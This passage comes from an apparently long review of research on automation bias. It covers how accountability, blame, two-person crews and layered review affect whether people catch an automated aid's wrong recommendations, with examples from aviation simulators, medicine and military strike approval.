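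People check less when checking takes more work. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students completed about 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. The effort of disagreeing matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag the error. They may have looked less carefully, or noticed errors and let them pass to avoid the typing. A bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, which suggests that the bonus was too small or that people were not consciously weighing effort against reward. An approval system creates the same imbalance if accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation.

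## Does being held accountable reduce these errors?

A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference to people checking an AI's work on greenhouse gas reports. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested a different kind of pressure, having to explain one's decisions to another person. In that experiment, accountability reduced commission errors, but only for people who were held accountable for certain aspects of their performance.

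### What people had to answer for

The researchers reused their earlier joystick task, with an aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong directives. They divided 181 students, none of them pilots, among five conditions, with about 36 in each. One group was not held accountable. The others expected an interview in which they would have to justify their overall performance, accuracy, speed or joystick tracking, depending on the group. A second monitor recorded whether students verified the aid's output, so the researchers did not have to rely on memory, which had been wrong for many of the pilots in the engine-fire experiment.

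| What the student expected to justify | Omission and commission errors | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Fewer than the non-accountable group | More |
| Accuracy | Fewer than the non-accountable group | More |
| Speed | No improvement | Among the least |
| Tracking | No improvement | Among the least |

All four accountable groups expected an interview, but the students accountable for speed or tracking did not improve, so the prospect of being questioned cannot by itself explain the improvement in the others. These students seem to have put their effort into whatever they would be asked about. Looking at a gauge takes time and draws attention away from the moving target, so a student worried about speed or tracking had a reason not to check the gauges.

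The groups that checked more also made fewer errors, which suggests that accountability works at least partly by getting people to look at the evidence. The Berlin experiments showed that people can open a reading without taking it in, but since errors fell here, people probably did take in what they saw in some of the extra checks.

An organisation that judges reviewers by how many recommendations they clear in a day is holding them accountable for speed. If reviewers behave like the students, it should expect no fewer errors and probably less checking.

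### Accountability or just a goal?

Parasuraman and Manzey objected in their 2010 review that the improvement may have come from having a specific goal. Students who expected questions about accuracy learned that accuracy was the goal, and they might have done just as well if they had been told to concentrate on it and expected no interview.

The experiment cannot rule this out. Let *g* be the reduction in errors from an accuracy goal alone, *a* the reduction from expecting an interview alone, and *i* any extra effect of combining them. The difference between the students accountable for accuracy and those who were not accountable is then

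*g* + *a* + *i*

and a single difference cannot show how large each part is. An experiment with four groups could separate them:

| | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| **No particular goal** | Baseline | Errors fall by *a* |
| **Told to put accuracy first** | Errors fall by *g* | Errors fall by *g* + *a* + *i* |

The crucial comparison is along the bottom row, among people who put accuracy first. If they do equally well whether or not they expect an interview, the accuracy goal explains the improvement. If they do better when they expect one, accountability improves performance further. The experimenters would have to record everyone's performance and tell all participants they were doing so. Otherwise, the interview groups might be more careful only because they knew they were being recorded.

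One of the results from 2000 counts somewhat against the objection. Students held accountable for their overall performance also improved, even though "overall performance" gave them little indication of which part of the task to favour. They may still have taken it to mean getting the answers right.

Another experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, comes close to testing a goal without accountability. The experimenters told some students that they must verify every directive and told the others only that they could. None of the students expected to justify anything afterwards. Those who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 wrong directives out of 6, compared with 3.84 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made no difference either.

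If a specific goal were enough, the instruction to verify should have reduced errors. But each training group had only 32 crews, half of them single students and half pairs, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight increase in errors to about 1.5 fewer per crew. An instruction to verify also prescribes a method, which people may follow mechanically, rather than a result such as accuracy. This evidence weakens Parasuraman and Manzey's objection, but nobody has refuted it.

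### Pilots who felt accountable

The results were different for professionals. In the 1998 flight experiment reported in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. They then compared the pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt. Those who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check the automation, and they made fewer errors.

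The study of 25 pilots found no significant effect of imposed accountability, but this is weak evidence that there was none. If the researchers split the pilots about evenly, even a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The 2000 experiment had about 36 students per group, enough to detect an effect of that size about nine times in ten.

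The link with felt accountability is a correlation, because the researchers controlled what they told each pilot but not how each pilot felt. Feeling accountable may well have led pilots to check more. Checking more could also have led pilots to feel more accountable, especially if they answered the questions about accountability after flying, as they did others in the study. A pilot who had just caught several problems might conclude that he had taken his responsibility seriously.

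A third factor could also explain both felt accountability and checking. Conscientious people may feel more answerable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Experience could produce the same correlation if the more experienced pilots, who were more prone to omission errors in this study, also felt less answerable in a simulator.

This pattern may also be due to chance, because the researchers found it after their planned comparison had shown no effect. Testing ten unrelated questionnaire items against errors, each at the usual 5% threshold, gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" link even if none is real.

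The pilot correlation also has little bearing on commission errors, because every pilot who saw the false fire message, the only wrong recommendation they received, shut the engine down, however accountable they felt. The difference in errors must therefore come almost entirely from failures that the automation did not announce. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more vigilant in general, but there is no sign that it stopped any of them from following the false message.

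Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported less automation bias among people who "perceived themselves as accountable", in two groups of participants. The same four researchers ran the 1998 pilot experiment, and the 1996 paper is probably an early report on some of the same work, so the two are probably not fully independent evidence. The wording also doesn't make clear whether being held accountable or feeling accountable reduced the bias.

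### Why students and pilots might differ

The earlier rule that a check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent, *pdL*, exceeds its cost, *k*, offers one explanation of why an interview might affect students more than pilots. Suppose that someone who has to justify a mistake also pays a personal price, *J*, such as embarrassment. From that person's point of view, checking is worthwhile when

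*pd*(*L* + *J*) > *k*

In Skitka's earlier joystick experiment, 6 of the aid's 94 directives were wrong. Even a student who would always spot an error by checking had reason to check only if a mistake was at least about 16 times as bad for them as the effort of a check. Pressing a wrong button did no harm, so *L* was close to zero, and the prospect of an embarrassing interview could easily be enough to make checking worthwhile. Being accountable for speed would have discouraged checking by raising *k*, because students would have had to explain every second they spent on a gauge.

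Pilots already have strong reasons to avoid shutting down a healthy engine, so an interview would add relatively little motivation. If this is right, accountability should help most when people feel they have little to lose by approving a wrong recommendation, and least when they already take the decision seriously.

This is only a possible explanation, and the greenhouse gas experiment doesn't fit it very well, because a bonus for accuracy should also give people a greater personal stake in avoiding mistakes. People may care more about looking foolish in front of someone than about a little extra money.

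### Later tests

Few researchers have followed up these experiments. In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Arizona State University), Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation: the 2000 student experiment and one by Shah and Bliss. Wilkins did not count the 1998 study of pilots, which produced the main negative result.

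Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat identification task, in which mistakes can mean firing on one's own side or missing an enemy. The students used an automated aid that was 60% reliable for some and 80% reliable for others. The experimenters held some students accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

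This study is the closest thing to an independent replication, and its task is nearer to military work than a joystick game is. But it is small, with only 13 students in each of the four groups if the researchers divided them evenly. A comparison of 13 accountable students with 13 others would miss even a large difference about half the time, so the gap between the two aids may have shrunk without disappearing.

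The measure also covers more than commission errors, since a student could misidentify a target by following wrong advice, missing something the aid failed to flag, or searching badly. An aid that is wrong four times in ten gives people an obvious reason to look for themselves. Accountability may reduce errors less when the aid is nearly always right and checking usually seems like wasted effort.

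#### Working alongside an automated partner

Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would still reduce errors without an authority figure in the room, as is usually the case for a reviewer at work. Wilkins argues that in the earlier research the experimenter stayed present and acted as an authority figure, so some of the improvement might have come from obedience.

Forty students supplied usable data. Each ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent ran another. Both had to treat as many patients as possible with a limited supply of doctors, nurses and surgeons, and the student could give staff to the agent. The agent shared staff about as generously as the student did. Half the students read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that no data was being collected because a hard drive had broken,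 and the experimenter left an unplugged drive in plain view to make the story believable.

| Average per student | Interview expected | "No data collected" |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The students who expected an interview gave away about 50% more staff. They treated fewer patients themselves while the agent treated more, and the small gain in the total was not statistically significant. One sentence on a slide apparently changed their behaviour, but it's unclear which part of the set-up did so. The comparison group expected no interview, but they also believed that nobody would have a record of what they did, so the students expecting one might have been more generous just because they knew the computer was recording them.

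Wilkins also tried to measure felt accountability by asking students how prepared they were to justify their decisions. Students who expected an interview gave slightly lower ratings (5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.95), a difference that chance could easily explain. The question may not measure felt accountability, because someone can feel well prepared when nothing is at stake. Wilkins suggests that students who believed there was no data may have been confident because nothing could contradict their account.

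The thesis's definition of accountability is also a problem. Following one used by Skitka's group, it defines accountability as a pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complex ways. This makes greater attentiveness part of what accountability means, so no experiment could find that accountability fails to increase it. Defining accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's decisions leaves open whether people respond by looking harder.

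León, Chiou and Wilkins (2020), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, report the same pattern in 40 participants and found that the accountable ones took longer to decide. The task, groups and results match the thesis so closely that this is almost certainly the same experiment, so it should count only once. Taking longer fits with thinking harder. The experiment shows that accountability can change how people work with a machine, but it did not test commission errors, because the agent never gave the students a wrong recommendation to accept or reject.

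#### Telling people that they are responsible

Reminding people that the decision is theirs takes less effort than an interview. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people choosing job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned either that it could make errors or that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers expected both messages to make people examine the applicants' data more carefully and rely less on shortcuts.

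Participants who received the message about errors checked more, but those who were told that they were responsible did not. In this task, more checking was associated with better decisions, measured by how many suitable applicants people selected.

The result is compatible with the 2000 experiment, because being told "you are responsible" is different from expecting to explain oneself to someone. But it counts against relying on a notice that the person who clicks "approve" is responsible. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, information about errors also worked better than a bare instruction. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, significantly fewer than students who were required to verify directives or students who were only allowed to.

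#### Tests with current AI systems

Research on over-reliance on AI has mostly focused on remedies other than accountability. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts the main approaches into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, for example by making them think before accepting an answer. Others help people judge how reliable the system is by providing explanations or confidence levels. Neither group includes accountability, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people who expected to justify their decisions about a current AI system's recommendations with people who did not.

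The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. A student in the 2000 study could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge, but a reviewer who doubts an AI's reading of a document or an image may have to redo much of the work. The prospect of an interview would therefore have to motivate the reviewer much more. Current systems can also offer a plausible explanation with each recommendation, and a reviewer who expects questions might repeat that explanation. Accountability would then improve the reviewer's answers in the interview without helping the reviewer catch more of the machine's errors.

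### How well has the finding held up?

Only two of these experiments held people accountable and recorded commission errors separately, and the same research group ran both. One found a clear benefit among students. The other found no significant effect among pilots, but it was too small to rule out an effect and included only one false message. Shah and Bliss's result is encouraging, but a real replication would need to be larger and count commission errors separately.

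The 2000 finding is therefore plausible but poorly replicated. It's reasonable to believe that people check more when they expect to justify the accuracy of their decisions, because the researchers assigned students to conditions, and those held accountable for accuracy checked more and made fewer errors. There is much less reason to predict the size of the effect or to assume that trained professionals would respond as the students did. It's also unknown how long the effect lasts. As Wilkins notes, most of these experiments were short, whereas a reviewer may approve recommendations for months before anyone asks about one of them.

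## When does accountability help, and when does it misfire?

Before turning to automation, Linda Skitka worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on how people react when they expect to justify their opinions. Tetlock's theory assumes that people save mental effort where they can, and it predicts different reactions depending on the audience and the timing:

- People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, move towards the audience's view. This spares them the work of weighing the arguments.
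- People who don't know the audience's view look for objections to their own thinking, because they can't tell which criticism to expect.
- People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said or did.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested these predictions on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion and half afterwards. Trained scorers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant a one-sided view and 3 meant recognising competing considerations.

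| Expected to justify opinions to | Thoughts written first | Opinion stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

In one experiment, accountability to someone of unknown views produced the most complex thinking, but only among people who had not yet stated an opinion. Among those who had, accountable people thought less complexly than anonymous ones. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, so the experiment did not test what happens when people find out late. The results suggest that people who write their reasons after a decision mostly defend it.

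People who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions towards those views. This happened only when they had time to write down their thoughts first, so they seem to have reasoned their way towards the audience's view rather than just pretending to share it. A reviewer who knows that a superior favours approval might come to believe that a doubtful recommendation is sound.

More complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by information of little value.

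*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the wider research, concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically when they learn they are accountable before they form an opinion and don't know their audience's view. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their decision. These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

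Wilkins objects that people at work usually do know their audience, such as their manager. This matters because *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Knowing what an audience wants is dangerous when people know which answer it prefers. The joystick students who expected to justify their accuracy also knew what the interviewer cared about, but they could please the interviewer by checking the gauges.

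### Answering for the method or the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, such as what evidence a reviewer consulted before approving a recommendation. Outcome accountability means having to answer for how the decision turned out, whatever the method, such as whether the recommendation was right.

Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous. Outcome accountability can punish bad luck and encourage people to manipulate their results. At the food company Heinz, division managers who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year changed the timing of shipments so they could report the required increases.

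Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to one, the other or a mixture. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The outcome group received scores for accuracy, while the process group received scores for their methods, based partly on how useful other forecasters found their written reasons.

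The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored their error from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On a question with two possible answers, the gap between the outcome and process groups is like giving the right answer a 63% chance instead of 59%. This gap grew over time. But process accountability led people to share their knowledge in ways that helped others forecast better.

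This advantage of outcome accountability may not carry over to approving strikes. The forecasters learned how their questions turned out, so they could tell which methods worked. A reviewer who rarely finds out whether an approval was wrong gets little feedback to learn from, and a superior can judge the reviewer on little besides the mistakes that happen to be discovered.

The paper also cites the 1999 joystick experiment as showing that outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising. That experiment compared students with and without an automated aid, so it does not support the claim.

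### A reviewer under pressure to approve

A reviewer of machine nominations might have a superior who wants many approvals and blames the reviewer for missed threats, and might seldom learn that an approval was wrong. The reviewer would be accountable, but under conditions very different from those Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

The reviewer knows which answer the superior prefers, so the easiest response is to look for reasons to approve. Checking slows the work down, and holding students in the joystick task accountable for speed did not reduce their errors. Each approval also makes later rejections harder, because rejecting a nomination that resembles ten earlier ones would raise awkward questions about those ten.

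Blame then lowers the amount of evidence the reviewer needs. Let *q* be the chance, in the reviewer's judgment, that a nomination is right. Let *A* be the blame for a wrong approval multiplied by the chance that it comes to light, and *M* the same for a missed threat. A reviewer who wants only to avoid blame approves when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*A*, or *q* > *A*/(*A* + *M*)

If approving a wrong nomination and missing a threat bring equal blame and are equally likely to come to light, a reviewer trying to minimize blame approves any nomination more likely right than wrong. If the blame stays equal but half of missed threats come to light and only one in 20 wrong approvals does, the same reviewer approves any nomination with more than about a 9% chance of being right (0.05/0.55), including ones that are probably wrong.

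Tetlock and Mellers point out that accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it also improves people's ability or information. To calculate the size of that change, suppose a reviewer checks 100 nominations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The available evidence points against all 20 wrong ones, but some of it is weak. From this evidence, the reviewer would classify 84% of cases correctly if right and wrong nominations were equally common.

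| Reviewer approves if the chance of being right is above | Wrong nominations approved, out of 20 | Right nominations rejected, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 2 | about 22 |
| 50% | about 8 | about 4 |
| 9% | about 16 | almost none |

The reviewer has the same skill and evidence in every row. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% doubles the commission errors, while the superior sees more approvals and fewer missed threats.

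The reviewer also has less incentive to check. If only one wrong approval in 20 is discovered, the expected burden of each is a twentieth of *J*, the personal burden of having to justify a mistake.

Real reviewers also want to avoid killing the wrong person, which would raise the threshold again. No experiment seems to have tested people reviewing automated recommendations under this combination of pressures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

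### Does following the machine protect a reviewer from blame?

Some military ethicists fear that soldiers will take less care if they can blame their technology for mistakes, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield*. Whether a machine protects people from blame depends on how others judge those who follow or override it.

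Medical cases provide the clearest evidence. In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what the jurors read about AI:

| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
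|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleeding, but the radiologist disagreed | nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct machine clearly increased blame, but agreeing with a wrong one did little to reduce it unless jurors knew the machine's error rate. The six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance if the researchers divided people evenly among the five versions of the case.

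A reviewer who rejects a correct nomination is in a similar position to the radiologist who overruled the AI. If an attack follows, investigators will find a record of the machine's warning and the reviewer's rejection. A reviewer who expects this has a reason to approve, even if they don't think the machine's recommendation would excuse a wrong approval.

How the radiologist reached the decision also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* used a similar case with 282 mock jurors, in which the radiologist always disagreed with a correct AI. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 75% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand. People seem more forgiving of someone who overrides a machine after forming an independent judgment.

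Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who accepted or rejected AI advice. Accepting the advice reduced perceived liability when the AI recommended standard treatment, but not when it recommended something unusual. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, may help explain this. In three studies with 628 people, which included military scenarios, they found that blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the agent was human or a machine. Following a nomination may therefore carry little risk of blame in a unit where approval is routine, and more where everyone expects reviewers to check.

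People also seem to punish a decision-maker no less for following AI advice than for following human advice (*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, 2025). Participants assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI ones, but only by about two points.

In military decisions, the pressure to approve may exist even without a machine's recommendation. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a suspected terrorist attack but endanger a child. People held a human pilot much more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. They blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

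In most of these studies, people judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear arguments from both sides and deliberate together, and a military inquiry has its own rules. The studies also measured how observers assign blame; they didn't test whether fear of blame changes what a reviewer does.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who follows a machine's recommendation may escape some blame and still receive more than they deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

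One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them misleading information and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

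Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the cause.

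Elish chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. An experiment on partly automated cars gives the pattern some independent support. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* found that people blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

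This kind of blame is unfair and a poor way to prevent errors, because fear of an inquiry will not help operators read a water level they cannot see.

### How much does the person contribute?

Elish's argument depends on how much control a person really had. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure a person's causal share in decisions made with a machine. If *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the machine's output, the share is

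*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. A person who always follows the machine has a share of 0, and one who ignores it completely has a share of 1. Suppose the machine flags half of all cases. Someone who agrees with it 90% of the time, equally often for flagged and unflagged cases, has a share of about 47%. At 99% agreement, the share is about 8%.

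The formula measures how independently a person decides, not how well, so someone who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1. A low share also doesn't excuse a particular mistake, because the measure describes a whole series of decisions and the person may have had a clear chance to reject the recommendation in that case.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) describes a later experiment with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair sorted items into intact and defective with help from an automated alert, while the other watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one about as good as the student at detecting defects and one much better.

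| | Aid as good as the student | Much better aid |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible share for the user | 69% | 12% |
| User's actual share | 81% | 49% |
| User's rating of own part (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating of the user's part (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Users correctly felt that they contributed less with the better aid. They still overrode it too often, which is the opposite of automation bias. Douer and Meyer suggest that people who feel they add little may interfere more than they should, or may become complacent.

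Observers noticed less of the difference between the two aids, so they gave users more credit for decisions that the better aid largely determined, but they did not overrate the users' part in general. This is modest evidence that outsiders hold people too responsible. Douer and Meyer also report an earlier study of a factory control room, in which managers considered operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. That result is closer to a reviewer's situation because managers decide whom to blame.

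### The commander's responsibility

Someone can still be answerable for a wrong strike even if the reviewer contributed little to it. A commander who chooses to rely on a system also helps decide how many nominations each reviewer handles, what evidence they see and how long they have. These choices largely determine whether a reviewer can catch a mistake. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that people are responsible for what an automated car does, even if it does most of the work, because they set its goals and supervise it.

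The commander may reply that nobody could have predicted the particular error. That is a reasonable defence against blame for the error, but not for using the system without finding out how often it fails. The defence is stronger if superiors imposed the system and withheld its test results, in which case they must answer for that choice. A commentary in Lawfare argues that responsible use of military AI requires a commitment from the whole institution.

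Even when the commander is responsible, a reviewer who had the time and evidence to recognise a mistake but approved the strike without looking is still answerable. But the decision to adopt a system fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than a hurried approval does. Commanders usually have more time to make that decision, and informed outsiders can question them beforehand about the system's error rate and how long reviewers will have for each nomination.

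## Do two-person crews and layers of review catch more errors?

An organisation that doesn't trust one reviewer to catch a machine's mistakes can add another, just as engineers add backup parts to equipment. If each part fails one time in ten, independently of the others, two will both fail one time in 100, and three will all fail one time in 1,000. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) points out that this reasoning may not carry over to people. Two people who share a task know about each other, so they don't succeed or fail independently.

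### Two students at one screen

Skitka designed the joystick experiment mainly to find out whether a second person helps. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often do simple tasks better in company, but they are also prone to social loafing, making less effort in a shared task than they would alone. In a 1989 study that Skitka cites, people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three.

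In each pair, the experimenters randomly chose one student as the pilot, who worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring the screen they shared. Co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to stand in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across all 96 crews, the average crew followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and almost 80% followed at least two. Crews also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and a second person made no significant difference there either.

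If each person would follow 54% of wrong directives (3.25 out of 6), and a pair went wrong only when both members would, partners who erred independently would follow 29%, or fewer than two out of 6. With 48 crews of each kind and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large. It could easily have missed a reduction of half an error per crew.

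However, co-pilots were badly placed to prevent commission errors. They had to look up from the arithmetic, notice that a gauge contradicted the directive, and speak before the pilot pressed the button. The partners may simply have been busy. Cymek and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether they were loafing, because the experimenters did not measure how much each student monitored the screen.

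#### Training and prompts

In this experiment, neither the order to verify nor the on-screen word "Verify" made a significant difference, but students who had a lesson about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong directives (2.59, against 3.84 with ordinary training). A 1998 conference abstract reports that the lesson reduced omission errors, but the later journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports that it reduced commission errors and not omission errors. Skitka's report to NASA gives the same result as the article.

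The lesson's own effect is less certain, because students who received it were also ordered to verify. Students who had only the order are the fair comparison, and they followed 3.31 on average. Skitka reports this gap of 0.72 as significant too, but the averages and spreads in the NASA report do not support that. With two groups of 32 crews, a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The lesson and order together clearly did better than ordinary training, but the lesson may have added little.

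#### Professional crews

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran a parallel study with 48 professional pilots in a NASA flight simulator. Neither training about automation bias nor a prompt to verify reduced the pilots' errors. This is weak evidence against training, because 48 pilots form at most 24 crews, so each of the several conditions had only a few crews.

According to Skitka, the simulation used only two-person crews and had no matching group of pilots flying alone. It shows that professional crews still make commission errors, but not how many errors the second pilot prevented.

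### Making less effort because someone else is checking

Cymek and colleagues describe two later experiments in Berlin, by Domeinski and others in 2007 and by Manzey and others in 2013, that measured how much each person checked. In both, people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less often than people working alone and had a higher risk of omission errors. Neither study compared a pair's combined work with one person's, so a pair might still have been safer overall.

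Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared people working alone with people working alongside a crewmate in a 2016 experiment. Thirty-six participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant, and supervised an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed a response. Fully checking a proposal required clicking on two readings. Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others learned that the crewmate at the next workstation was supervising the same automation, and that only their joint performance would count.

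| | Full checks, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| A pair, if a check by either member counts | 125.00 | 87% |

Members of a pair made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. Together, the two members covered slightly more proposals than one person did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person.

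The averages support a milder conclusion, that loafing seems to have removed about half the benefit of adding a second person. If both members of a pair had checked as often as people working alone, and had overlapped only by chance, together they would have checked about 137 of the 144 proposals, about 25 more than one person alone. The pairs actually checked about 13 more, and an experiment with about nine pairs is too small to show whether that gain was real or due to chance.

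Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes or so. People working alone checked slightly more as the 48-minute session went on, while members of pairs checked slightly less. The advantage may therefore not last through a reviewer's shift, which is much longer.

Members of pairs knew they were not solely responsible for the automation, yet their reports of how motivated and liable they had felt did not differ significantly from those of people working alone. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, asking reviewers may not tell an organisation whether they are loafing.

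#### When a second person did help

The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, the pairs did no better than one person.

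When members of a pair instead expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone. Two of them together therefore did better than one person.

This fits the 2000 accountability experiment, in which students checked more when they expected to justify their accuracy. Feedback puts milder pressure on people because they don't have to explain themselves. The experiment also suggests why a second signature can do harm. If an inquiry would blame the whole team, each member has less reason to look carefully, and adding a person spreads the blame further.

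McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and found none in which two people detected errors better than one. Two of the studies concern aviation and three concern chemical manufacturing, and these probably include the crew and Berlin experiments, so the review provides less independent support than it seems to. Cymek's pairs who expected individual feedback are an exception to the general pattern.

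#### Checking after someone else

In most approval systems, reviewers work one after another, so the second can learn how good the first is. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

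*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), by researchers at the same university, replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. The pictures were blurred except in a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board was uncovered. Half the students worked alone, and half received boards on which an industrial robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were right for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects.

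Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their effort as high. The students in the robot group apparently kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it uncovered, much like the Berlin students who opened the right reading without taking it in. A log of what a second reviewer opened would not show this kind of loafing.

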